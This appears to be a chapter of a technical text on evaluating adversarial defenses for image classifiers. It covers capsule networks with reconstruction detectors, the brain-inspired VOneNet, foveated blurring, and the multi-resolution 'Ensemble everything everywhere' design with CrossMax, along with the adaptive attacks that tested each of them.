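Most classifiers must label every image, but some, like the deep RBF networks, can reject an image instead. Rejection makes attacks harder, because an attacker must get the network to accept an image as well as mislabel it. It also makes a defense easier to evaluate incorrectly.

Capsule networks are a good case to study because researchers have made two separate claims about them. The first is that they classify adversarial images better than ordinary convolutional networks, and the second is that they can detect an adversarial image by trying to reconstruct it. Evidence for one claim doesn't support the other, and testing them requires different attacks.

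### Capsules and routing by agreement

A capsule is a group of units that together describe one entity, such as a wheel or a whole car. In Sabour, Frosst and Hinton's 2017 version, each capsule outputs a vector, whereas an ordinary unit outputs one number. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the entity is present, and its direction encodes the entity's properties. *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) replaced the vector with a 4×4 matrix for the entity's pose (its relation to the viewer) and a separate number for the probability.

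Capsules in one layer vote on the capsules in the next. Capsule i multiplies its vector u_i by a learned matrix to predict the output of each capsule j above it:

$$\hat u_{j|i} = W_{ij}\,u_i$$

The position and angle of a wheel imply a position and angle for the car, so the parts of a real car should cast similar votes. Routing by agreement gives such votes more weight. It starts with equal weights c_ij and repeats these steps a few times:

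$$s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat u_{j|i}, \qquad v_j = g(s_j), \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{a_{ik}}}$$

Here g scales the vector to a length below 1 without changing its direction, and a_ij is the running total of the dot products v_j · û_{j|i}, which are large when the vote û_{j|i} and the output v_j agree.

For example, suppose three capsules all vote (2, 0) for "cat", while their votes for "dog" are (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 2). With equal weights and the usual squashing function, the cat capsule has length 0.90 and the dog capsule 0.50. After one update of the weights, the cat capsule's length rises to 0.96 and the dog capsule's falls to 0.28, because the scattered votes for "dog" have lost most of their weight.

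Matrix capsules do the routing differently. Each upper capsule fits a bell curve to the votes it receives and switches on if they form a tight cluster. In both versions, an attacker's gradient has to pass back through every round of routing.

### The claim of better classification

Hinton and colleagues tested their capsule network on smallNORB, which contains grayscale stereo photographs of toys in five classes. With 310,000 parameters, it misclassified 1.8% of clean images, compared with 5.2% for an ordinary network with 4.2 million parameters. The capsule network lost much less accuracy than the ordinary one under FGSM and an iterated version of FGSM. After untargeted FGSM, its accuracy never fell below 20%, while the ordinary network's fell well below that.

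Random guessing scores 20% on five classes, so this floor is weak evidence that the defense is strong. An attack that can move an image across a class boundary should be able to push accuracy toward zero. If accuracy stops at the guessing level, that suggests the attack has damaged the image without steering it toward a wrong class.

Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) also acknowledged in *DARCCC* that capsule networks were more robust than ordinary networks to white-box attacks but just as vulnerable to black-box ones. A 2022 review, *Effectiveness of the Recent Advances in Capsule Networks*, reasonably concludes from this that the white-box attacks were probably ineffective against capsules.

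Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, used stronger attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the network. They trained capsule and ordinary networks to nearly equal clean accuracy on four datasets. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the change, so a larger number means a more robust network. The boundary attack uses only the network's final label, and DeepFool repeatedly steps toward the nearest class boundary as if the network were linear.

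| Attack | Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, random target class | Ordinary | 1.40 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| | Capsule | 1.82 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Boundary attack | Ordinary | 3.07 | 1.24 | 2.42 | 1.38 |
| | Capsule | 3.26 | 0.93 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| DeepFool, any wrong class | Ordinary | 1.07 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| | Capsule | 2.02 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

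Michels and colleagues concluded that capsule networks are as easy to fool as ordinary ones. The C&W and boundary attack results fit that conclusion, since the capsule network did better only on MNIST. The DeepFool results seem to conflict with it, since DeepFool needed about twice as large a change on the capsule network for three of the four datasets.

DeepFool accepts any wrong class, so it should find smaller changes than C&W, which had to reach a randomly chosen one. It always did on the ordinary networks, but on the capsule networks it needed larger changes than C&W for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. DeepFool was therefore failing on the capsule networks, and its results are weak evidence of how robust they are.

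### Attacking the votes

Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, suspected that routing obscures the gradient. They built a capsule network on top of a ResNet-18, so that an ordinary ResNet-18 could serve as the baseline, and attacked it in two ways. One attack ran PGD on the lengths of the final capsules. The other, the vote attack, skipped the routing. It took the plain average of all the votes for each class, squashed it, and used its length as the class score. These are the accuracies without adversarial training, at epsilon 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.047 on SVHN:

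| Test | ResNet-18 | Capsules, attack on outputs | Capsules, attack on votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 92.2% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 16.6% | 44.6% | 26.2% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0% | 17.3% | 4.8% |
| SVHN, PGD | 0.1% | 34.8% | 8.1% |

The vote attack removed most of the capsule network's apparent advantage over the ResNet-18. Gu and colleagues did not count the rest as robustness, because the capsule network has more parameters and a better attack might lower its accuracy further.

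In a transfer test by Gu and colleagues, 97.5% of the adversarial examples made with PGD on an ordinary ResNet-18 also fooled the capsule network. PGD fools the ResNet-18 on practically every image, so the capsule network's accuracy under this attack was probably only 2 or 3%. Gu and colleagues attribute the high transfer rate to the ResNet-18 design that both networks share. Even so, a transfer attack that fools the network more often than both white-box attacks is a sign of gradient masking.

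The vote attack also skips the routing in the forward pass, so BPDA, which would run the routing there and substitute the plain average only in the backward pass, might work even better.

The attack's strength depends heavily on how it combines the votes. When Gu and colleagues computed a loss for each vote and averaged them, PGD left 43.3% accuracy instead of 4.8%. They think a few votes with very large losses dominated the gradient. Feng and colleagues found the same problem in attacks on Bayesian networks.

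### Capsules with adversarial training

Gu and colleagues also ran the comparison with a matched baseline. They trained the networks on eight-step PGD and tested them with 40 steps.

| Dataset | Network and training attack | Clean | Attack on outputs | Attack on votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 79.5% | 43.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Capsules, outputs | 75.0% | 45.5% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Capsules, outputs and votes | 76.4% | 49.6% | 44.1% |
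| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 87.9% | 36.1% | – |
| SVHN | Capsules, outputs | 86.0% | 33.4% | 30.4% |
| SVHN | Capsules, outputs and votes | 83.9% | 39.1% | 34.9% |

Under the attack on the outputs, the best capsule networks beat the ResNet-18 by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on SVHN. Under the vote attack, the lead on CIFAR-10 shrinks to 0.2 points, and the capsule network trails by 1.1 on SVHN. Its clean accuracy is also three to four points lower. AutoAttack and transferred examples might widen the gap, since the transfer attack was the strongest against the networks without adversarial training.

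Training against the vote attack alone did not work. That attack bypasses the routing, so training can change the routing to cancel the effect of the altered votes without fixing the rest of the weakness.

*RobCaps* (2023) reports that PGD adversarial training at epsilon 0.03 makes DeepCaps, a deeper capsule network, more robust on CIFAR-10 and on the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB. The baseline is DeepCaps without adversarial training, so the gain measures the effect of the training, not of the capsules.

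### Rebuilding the image from the winning capsule

The claim about detection relies on the capsule network's decoder, a small network with two hidden layers that has no role in classification. The decoder reconstructs the input image from the vector of the winning class's capsule, with all other capsules set to zero. During training, it uses the capsule of the true class instead, and the loss includes the ℓ2 distance between the image and its reconstruction.

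Frosst and colleagues noticed that this gives a test for adversarial images. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a 6 until the network labels it a 1. The decoder has only ever learned to draw 1s from that capsule, so it draws something like a 1, which is far from the input. The network rejects any image x with

$$d(x) = \|r(v_{\text{win}}) - x\|_2 > \theta$$

where r is the decoder, v_win the winning capsule's vector and θ a threshold. They set θ at the 95th percentile of the distances on clean validation images, so the detector rejects 5% of clean images by mistake. They didn't tune θ against any attack.

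The reconstruction test also works on networks without capsules. This paper and its successor, *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019; not the Qin who retested the feature-denoising networks), both added decoders to ordinary networks of the same size. One of these networks has its last hidden layer split into one group of units per class, and all but the winning group are masked before the layer is passed to the decoder. This network is a good matched baseline because it has the decoder and the masking but no routing.

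### Scoring a detector on 1,000 images

An attack on a network with a detector succeeds only if the network misclassifies the image and the detector accepts it. Qin and colleagues call the share of attacked images that meet both conditions the undetected rate.

The detector rejects about 50 of the 1,000 clean images. The network misclassifies six of the 1,000 and accepts two of those six, so it accepts and correctly labels about 948. That figure, about 94.8%, is the one to compare with the clean accuracy of a network that never rejects.

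Next, an attacker alters all 1,000 images with the strongest attack in the paper, which also targets the decoder. The network misclassifies 881 of them and labels the other 119 correctly. The detector rejects 502 of the 881 and accepts 379, so the undetected rate is 37.9% of the 1,000 images.

Reporting only that the detector catches 57% of adversarial images (502 of 881) would be a mistake, because the detection rate alone doesn't show how many wrong labels get through. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on all 1,000 images and the detector catches 900 of them, while another fools it on 100 and the detector catches none. The detection rates are 90% and 0%, but 100 wrong labels get through in both cases.

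The false-alarm rate should be reported with the undetected rate, because a detector that rejects everything has an undetected rate of zero. Whether a false-alarm rate is acceptable also depends on how common attacks are. If one upload in 1,000 is adversarial, a 5% false-alarm rate means about 50 clean images are rejected for each attack. The 62.1% is not robust accuracy in the usual sense, because 502 of those 621 images got no label. A fair baseline would be an adversarially trained classifier that also rejects 5% of clean images, for instance those it is least confident about.

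### Fooling the classifier and the decoder together

Ordinary PGD ignores the decoder, so it produces images that the decoder redraws badly. Both papers therefore tested attacks that also lower the reconstruction distance. The version by Qin and colleagues alternates two steps:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta - \alpha(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta d)\big)$$

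L is the classification loss, d is the reconstruction distance, α is the step size, and β, tuned for each network and dataset, sets the balance between fooling the classifier and fooling the decoder. The table gives results for untargeted attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. Each pair of figures gives the share of images the network misclassified, then the share it both misclassified and accepted.

| Dataset and epsilon | Capsules, ordinary PGD | Capsules, PGD with reconstruction | Ordinary network with masked decoder, PGD with reconstruction |
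|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99% / 0% | 88.1% / 37.9% | 99.4% / 87.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 87% / 51% | 84.9% / 75.5% | 91.5% / 86.0% |
| SVHN, 0.1 | 99% / 68% | 98.9% / 97.5% | 99.9% / 99.5% |

On MNIST, the detector rejected every image from ordinary PGD, but more than a third got through once the attack included the decoder. On SVHN it rejected almost nothing. Far more images from Qin and colleagues' attack than from ordinary PGD are both misclassified and accepted. That matters more than the fact they stress, that their attack fools the classifier less often.

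The capsule network had the lowest undetected rate on all three datasets, with a large lead on MNIST and a small one on SVHN. However, the attack in that test sent its gradient through the routing, so Gu and colleagues repeated the test with the vote attack in the classification step. On Fashion-MNIST, their capsule network's undetected rate was 78.2% when PGD attacked the capsule outputs and the decoder. It rose to 86.1% when the attack targeted the votes instead of the capsule outputs, which was higher than the 81.2% for the ordinary network with the masked decoder. On MNIST, the vote attack raised the capsule network's rate from 57.8% to 67.1%. Much of the capsules' advantage as detectors therefore depended on the attack going through the routing, as did their advantage as classifiers.

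These rates could rise further. Tuning one β for a whole dataset is weaker than trying several on each image and counting the image as broken if any of them works. The alternating steps also keep lowering d after it has fallen below θ, which gains the attacker nothing. A more direct attack would take each wrong class t in turn and maximize

$$\min\Big(s_t - \max_{i \ne t} s_i,\ \ \lambda\,\big(\theta - d_t(x')\big)\Big)$$

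where the s_i are the class scores, d_t is the distance to the drawing from capsule t, and λ puts the two terms on a similar scale. This loss is consistent, because it is positive exactly when the network picks class t and accepts the image.

### The logit-matching attack

Detectors often fail because their designers study the images that existing attacks produce and assume that all adversarial examples share the peculiarities of those images. Tramèr and colleagues chose "The Odds are Odd", a 2019 detector, to illustrate this.

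The detector assumes that adversarial images are more sensitive to noise than clean ones. It compares the lead of the predicted class y over another class i with the average lead on many noisy copies of the image:

$$\big(z_y(x) - z_i(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[z_y(x+\eta) - z_i(x+\eta)\big]$$

where the z values are the class scores (logits) and η is the noise. If this drop exceeds a threshold for any class i, the network rejects the image. Suppose that a typical clean image has a lead of 10 that falls to 9.5 with noise, a drop of 0.5, and that the threshold is 2. PGD pushes the wrong class as far ahead as it can, so its images might have a lead of 40 that falls to 30. C&W stops as soon as the label flips, so its images might have a lead of 0.1 that noise turns into −3. The detector rejects both kinds, for opposite reasons.

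An adversarial image with an ordinary lead and ordinary sensitivity to noise would pass. To make one, Tramèr and colleagues picked a real image x_t from another class and used PGD to minimize

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

so that the altered image x′ got nearly the same scores as a clean picture of that class. This always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the images when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it used ten kinds. They then averaged the matching objective over noisy copies, as in EOT, so that the scores matched under noise too. The detection rate on CIFAR-10 at epsilon 8/255 fell to 0%, from a claimed 71.4%. That is below the detector's false-alarm rate, so the adversarial images looked more normal to it than clean images do.

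The designers had also tried EOT, but they used the usual PGD objective, which still gave the wrong class an abnormally large lead. Logit matching is a useful first attack on any detector that uses the network's scores or features. It may work less well on an adversarially trained classifier, whose scores are hard to match within epsilon. Tramèr and colleagues left that combination as an open question.

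### When the altered image looks like its new class

Some attacks beat Frosst and colleagues' detector, but to get a low reconstruction distance, the attacker has to make the image resemble what the decoder produces for the wrong class. Several of the SVHN images they altered to be classified as 0 did look like zeros. Frosst and colleagues argued that if a person would also call the image a 0, it is no longer adversarial and the network is right to accept it.

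Their pictures are poor evidence for this because the attack took 100 steps of 0.01 and the limit grew with each step, so epsilon reached 1, which allows the attacker to replace the image entirely. Qin and colleagues made a stronger case with a limit of 25/255 on SVHN. They showed randomly chosen undetected images, many of which resembled the target digit when the attack was on the capsule network, but few when it was on the ordinary networks. On Fashion-MNIST, attacks on the capsule network also succeeded much more often between classes that look alike, such as a shirt and a T-shirt. This pattern was much weaker for the ordinary networks.

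Gu and colleagues saw some digits turn into the target class even at 12/255. Other images barely changed, particularly those with large digits or thin strokes. The vote attack and the attack on the outputs produced similar-looking images.

The argument probably covers some of the undetected images, but nobody in these studies measured how many. Qin and colleagues did not ask people to label the images, which an evaluator could easily do. If 379 of 1,000 images go undetected and people assign 200 of them to the new class, the remaining 179 are adversarial under any definition. The 200 would mean that epsilon is too large for the dataset, and the evaluator would then have to apply the same smaller limit to every network in the comparison.

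There is little evidence that the detector works on larger or more varied images. Qin and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a deeper decoder and 92.2% clean accuracy. They compared three capsule networks and found that the decoder works best when it receives only the winning capsule. They didn't include an ordinary network as a baseline in that test, and their examples of images changing class come from the simpler datasets. They doubted that the method would work on ImageNet, because two photographs of the same thing can be far apart in ℓ2 distance and because a code for one object can't describe the background.

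*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) continues this work. It adds a training loss that feeds the winning capsule's reconstruction back into the classifier and penalizes the network if the reconstruction gets a different label from the input. It also adds a detector based on the same check. An attack has to pass this check too, so an evaluator would need to add a third term for it to the loss above.

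## Checking designs modelled on biological vision

Capsules are based on a loose idea of how people recognize objects from their parts. Other designers copy the visual system more directly, by using recordings from monkeys' brains or by imitating the small movements of the human eye. They reason that adversarial examples rarely fool people, so a network that processes images more as people do should resist them too. That is a good reason to try such a design, but an evaluator still has to test it with attacks, as with any other design.

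### How VOneNet copies the visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, compared 30 image classifiers with recordings from 102 neurons in the V1 of macaque monkeys. Networks whose features better predicted the neurons' responses tended to be more accurate under weak white-box attacks, with a correlation of 0.85. The three adversarially trained networks predicted the responses best, and without them the correlation was 0.73.

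VOneNet replaces the first block of an ordinary network with a fixed model of V1. The rest of the network learns from ImageNet in the usual way.

The V1 model starts with 512 filters of 25 × 25 pixels that respond to stripes. Each is a Gabor function, a wave that fades out from its center:

$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y}\exp\!\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_r^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{y_r^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right)\right]\cos(2\pi f x_r+\varphi)$$

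Here x_r and y_r are the pixel coordinates rotated to the filter's angle, f is the number of stripes per unit of distance, φ shifts the stripes sideways, and the two σ values set the filter's size. Dapello and colleagues drew most of these values at random from distributions that neuroscientists had measured in monkeys, and kept them fixed during training.

Half the filters feed "simple cells", which set negative responses to zero, as ReLU does. The other half feed "complex cells", which combine the responses a and b of two filters whose stripes lie a quarter of a cycle apart:

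$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$$

Suppose stripes in the image line up with the first filter, so that a = 1 and b = 0. If the stripes move sideways by a quarter of a cycle, a becomes 0 and b becomes 1 or −1. The simple cell's response falls from 1 to 0, but the complex cell's response stays at 0.71.

The last stage adds random noise, because a real neuron's response to the same picture varies from one presentation to the next. The variance of its spike count is about equal to the mean, so the model adds Gaussian noise with a variance equal to each unit's activation. It first scales the activations to match the responses of real neurons over 25 milliseconds, which average 0.324 spikes per image. A unit at that level has noise with a standard deviation of 0.57, nearly twice its signal. The network can still classify images because later layers combine many channels and positions, which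 averages out much of the noise.

VOneNet's noise stays on during training and testing. It follows a fixed rule, so the rest of the network has to learn to work despite it. Parametric noise injection also trains with noise, but it lets training shrink the noise to almost nothing in most layers.

### What VOneNet gained, and at which epsilon

Dapello and colleagues attacked the whole network with 64 steps of untargeted PGD on 5,000 ImageNet images. They wrote the noise in a form that lets the gradient pass through it, and averaged the gradient over ten noise draws at each step. With a per-pixel limit of 1/255, averaging reduced accuracy under attack from 36.4% to 30.3%.

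The table gives their results for a VOneNet built from a ResNet-50. The last column, calculated from the differences they reported, is for a version without noise in training or testing. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes.

| Attack | With noise | Trained and tested without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 71.7% | 74.3% |
| Per-pixel limit, 1/1020 | 61.9% | 29.7% |
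| Per-pixel limit, 1/255 | 30.3% | 1.1% |
| ℓ2 limit, 0.15 | 65.3% | 43.7% |
| ℓ2 limit, 0.6 | 44.3% | 4.2% |
| ℓ1 limit, 40 | 64.2% | 40.5% |
| ℓ1 limit, 160 | 40.4% | 3.9% |
| Average of the six attacks | 51.1% | 20.5% |

A plain ResNet-50 averaged 16.4% accuracy over the six attacks, so the Gabor filters and the two cell types added about 4 points on their own and the noise added about 31. At 1/255, the version without noise scored barely above the plain network's 0.8%.

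These limits are very small. A change of 1/1020 is a quarter of one brightness step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. At 4/255, the attack reduced the VOneNet's accuracy to nearly that of random guessing. Dapello and colleagues report that the VOneNet withstands changes about four times larger than the plain ResNet-50 can.

Their checks on the attack were better than most. Accuracy fell to zero as the limit grew, and the attack got stronger with more steps until it leveled off. They also searched over step sizes and numbers of draws at 1/255 on 500 images. Using 128 draws per step lowered accuracy from 29.2% to 26.0%, and taking 1,000 steps instead of 64 lowered it by only another half point. Random restarts did not make the attack stronger.

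### How much of the gain stays when the noise is off

Dapello and colleagues also trained a VOneNet with noise, then switched the noise off for both the attack and the prediction. The network kept more than half of its gain over the plain ResNet-50, so its average accuracy was above roughly 34%, compared with 20.5% for the version that never had noise. A second white-box attack, which searches along the boundary between classes, gave nearly the same results as PGD on this deterministic network.

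This is much stronger evidence than the same test gave for parametric noise injection, where most networks fell below their baselines. Training with noise seems to have given this network better weights. The rest of the gain depends on noise at test time. An evaluator should check that part with adversarial examples made on the network with its noise off, the kind of attack that broke stochastic activation pruning.

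The noise helps much less without the filters. When Dapello and colleagues added the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, its average gain across attacks and common image corruptions was less than half that of the full VOneNet. Extra channels don't explain the VOneNet's gain, since versions with 64 or 128 channels resisted attack better than the standard one with 512.

The evidence that a closer match to V1 causes robustness is weaker. The VOneNets with and without noise predict the monkeys' neurons about equally well, yet their accuracy under attack differs by 31 points. Drawing the filter properties from uniform distributions instead of the measured ones did not clearly change average accuracy under attack. Removing the complex cells lowered it by 4.5 points and removing the filters for fine stripes lowered it by 3.8, so these parts matter, but far less than the noise.

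### VOneNet beside adversarial training

Dapello and colleagues compared their VOneNet with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255. The corruptions in the last column are ordinary image problems such as blur, snow and noise.

| Network | Clean | Average of six attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
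| VOneNet from ResNet-50 | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

The abstract reports that VOneNets beat the best earlier methods by 3%. That figure compares averages of the last two columns, which are 45.6% for the VOneNet and 42.3% for adversarial training. Under attack alone, adversarial training was 1.2 points ahead despite its much lower clean accuracy, and the attacks were at most a quarter as strong as the per-pixel attack it was trained against. The VOneNet's advantages are higher accuracy on clean and corrupted images and less computation in training.

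Dapello and colleagues suggest combining the V1 model with adversarial training but did not test it. A test would need a VOneNet and a plain ResNet-50, both adversarially trained at 4/255, with enough noise draws per step that the training attack works equally well on both.

### Retinas, blurred edges and other successors

Later versions of VOneNet have mostly aimed at common corruptions. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) applies the design to Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 photographs, and tests it on 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, add a model of the processing that happens before signals reach the cortex, also to address corrupted images. They removed the random noise from the VOneNets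 they used, which is reasonable for corruptions because the noise-free version did slightly better on them in the 2020 tests. But the noise accounted for nearly all of the resistance to attack, so these models' gains on corrupted images are not evidence of adversarial robustness.

The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) covers two other approaches. One combines several V1 models, each suited to a particular attack or corruption. As with any ensemble, a fair test has to attack all the members together, because an attacker who knows about the combination can do so. The other approach trains a network on ImageNet and on recordings from a macaque's visual cortex at the same time.

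Foveated designs copy the eye, which sees sharply only at the center of its gaze, by keeping an image sharp around one point and blurring it more toward the edges. Luo and colleagues proposed such a defense in 2015. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) cites it among past ideas that did not work.

Blurring weakens random changes. If an attacker raises or lowers each pixel by 8/255 at random, averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the typical change to a quarter. But if the attacker changes all 16 pixels in the same direction, averaging leaves the full 8/255 change. A blur with a fixed center is an ordinary linear layer with an exact gradient, so standard PGD can find such changes. If the network picks the center at random, the attack should average its gradients over many centers.

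### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) presents a three-part design that draws on the idea of seeing one image at several levels of sharpness. The eye constantly makes tiny jumps, so the brain receives a stream of slightly different views, while a classifier receives one still picture.

The first part replaces the image with four copies at different resolutions. For a CIFAR image, these are 32 × 32, 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, and the design then enlarges the copies to one size. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, and randomly changes its contrast and color. The network receives the four copies stacked as 12 channels instead of the usual three. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, replaced its first and last layers, and trained it for a few more epochs with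 a very small learning rate.

The second part takes predictions from many layers instead of only the last. A linear layer on top of each intermediate layer predicts the class from that layer's features. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when PGD-type attacks fooled the final layer, most earlier layers still recognized the original class. Attacks on early layers left late layers mostly correct, and vice versa. But each layer's accuracy fell to zero when they attacked it directly, so the result shows only that an attack on one layer doesn't incidentally fool every other layer. Similarly, the intermediate states of deep equilibrium models seemed robust until an attack targeted them.

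The third part, CrossMax, combines the layers' predictions.

### How CrossMax combines the layers

Averaging the layers' scores lets an attacker win by making one layer extremely confident. CrossMax limits the influence of any one layer in three steps:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. For each class, subtract the highest remaining score that any layer gives it.
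3. For each class, output the k-th highest of the results across layers.

The released code uses k = 3. For example, take three layers, two classes and k = 2, and suppose that an attacker has fooled only layer C:

| Layer | Dog | Cat | Dog after steps 1 and 2 | Cat after steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| C | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |

The average score is 2 for dog and 7 for cat, so averaging wrongly gives cat. Under CrossMax, the second-highest value is 0 for dog and −2 for cat, so CrossMax correctly gives dog.

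In the example, dog's output is 0 because a layer's top score minus itself is always 0, and it stays at 0 under any small change to the image. Cat's output depends only on layer A. An attack that follows this gradient gets no information about how to fool layer B, or how to lower the score for dog except through layer A. Once layer A changes enough, the output switches to another layer and the gradient changes abruptly, much as it does when the winners change in a k-winners-take-all layer.

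If every layer gave the same scores, the second step would also reduce each class's score to exactly 0, even if those scores strongly favoured one class. CrossMax's decision therefore depends partly on how much the layers' scores differ.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested variants of the rule on ten separately trained ResNet-18 networks. Under attack at epsilon 4/255, accuracy was 22% with the two subtractions in this order, 0% with the order reversed and 4% with neither subtraction. They repeated the comparison on their full design and concluded that CrossMax was "very likely not accidentally masking gradients".

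### The claimed accuracy

Their best network without adversarial training combined three copies of the design. Its accuracy under the version of AutoAttack for random networks, at epsilon 8/255, was 71.9% on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100. The leading adversarially trained models on RobustBench at the time had 73.7% and 42.7%. A few epochs of training on FGSM examples raised the combined network's accuracy to 78.1% and 51.3%.

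The CIFAR-10 results come from only 128 test images, so sampling error alone is about four points. The scoring is also doubtful. For the best CIFAR-100 network, the headline figure is 48.2%, but the results list 40.6% and 37.3% beside the names of AutoAttack's two attacks. If an image counts as robust only when every attack fails, the overall figure can't exceed the lowest one. The headline figure probably comes from classifying the final images again with new random noise, which lets the network correctly classify some that had already fooled it.

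As a different kind of evidence, Fort and Lakshminarayanan changed a plain gray image to maximize the score of a class, such as apple. On most networks this produces a noisy pattern, but on theirs it produced something that looks like an apple. They proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust.

### The attack, and an error in its first version

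Before trying any new attack, Zhang and colleagues made two checks that suggested something was wrong. They first plotted the loss around an image and found a surface covered in spikes, on which PGD is unlikely to succeed. Fixing the random numbers made the surface much smoother, though it still had a local minimum that could trap an attack. Averaging the loss over many draws also smoothed it, apart from small spikes.

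Next they used a test that Zimmermann and colleagues proposed in 2022. The evaluator replaces the last layer of the defended network with a new one, trained so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. An attack that fails on this altered network must be too weak, because the examples are known to exist. The original attack succeeded on only 60% of the images. An evaluator can apply this test to almost any module without working out how to break the module first.

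To build a stronger attack, they replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' scores, ran PGD on that network, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the original network. With the average, the gradient includes every layer at once. The table shows the effect of each addition at epsilon 8/255, on 100 test images, for networks they trained with the released code.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
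|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the network without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, and a loss that compares class scores | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Removing CrossMax made the biggest difference on CIFAR-10, about 21 points. The second attack used AutoAttack's step-adjusting PGD with 100 draws per step. It started with a limit three times the final 8/255 and gradually shrank it, which helps an attack find a promising direction early. Using fewer draws weakened this attack, and using more than 100 did not consistently strengthen it.

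The final CIFAR-10 accuracy is about what random guessing would give. The design may still have some robustness, but far less than any good adversarially trained network. Zhang and colleagues could not attack the adversarially trained versions because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them. The claim that the design adds 5 to 9 points to the best adversarial training therefore relies on AutoAttack results, and AutoAttack overstated the accuracy of the design without adversarial training by about 51 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100.

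An earlier version of the attack paper wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the mistake. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change to the image was about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and could in theory reach 160/255. Tramèr, the team's senior member, publicly acknowledged the error.

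In the corrected version, one program saves the altered images to disk, and a separate one runs the original defense on them and compares them with the original images. Any evaluator can use this method, which catches both attacks that exceed epsilon and attacks that target the wrong network, as happened with stochastic activation pruning.

Fort also ran his own adaptive attack on a larger version with predictions from all 54 layers he used, and reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. This doesn't conflict with the result in the table, which is for a different network. His figure is an upper bound and is still less than half of the original 48%.

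### Why gradients that look like the target class did not prove robustness

Zhang and colleagues accept that robust networks often have gradients that make sense to people. But a network with interpretable gradients isn't necessarily robust. An earlier defense, ME-Net, also had interpretable gradients, and Tramèr and colleagues found it only moderately robust.

One reason is that drawing an apple on a gray image is a different task from attacking a photograph. Drawing takes hundreds of steps and has no tight limit on the change, so small spikes in the loss hardly matter. The resulting image shows that the network's gradient points the right way over large distances. An attack within 8/255 needs a useful gradient over very short distances, where the loss was full of spikes.

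The other reason is that Fort and Lakshminarayanan also produced recognizable pictures from ordinary, undefended classifiers by adding parts of their defense to the attack. A plain attack on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, produced noise. Adding random noise and random shifts made shapes appear, and building the change to the image out of many resolutions gave clear pictures. In their defense, the noise, shifts and resolutions are part of the network, so every gradient passes through them. The pictures may therefore look natural because of the input stage, whether or not the classifier behind it is robust.

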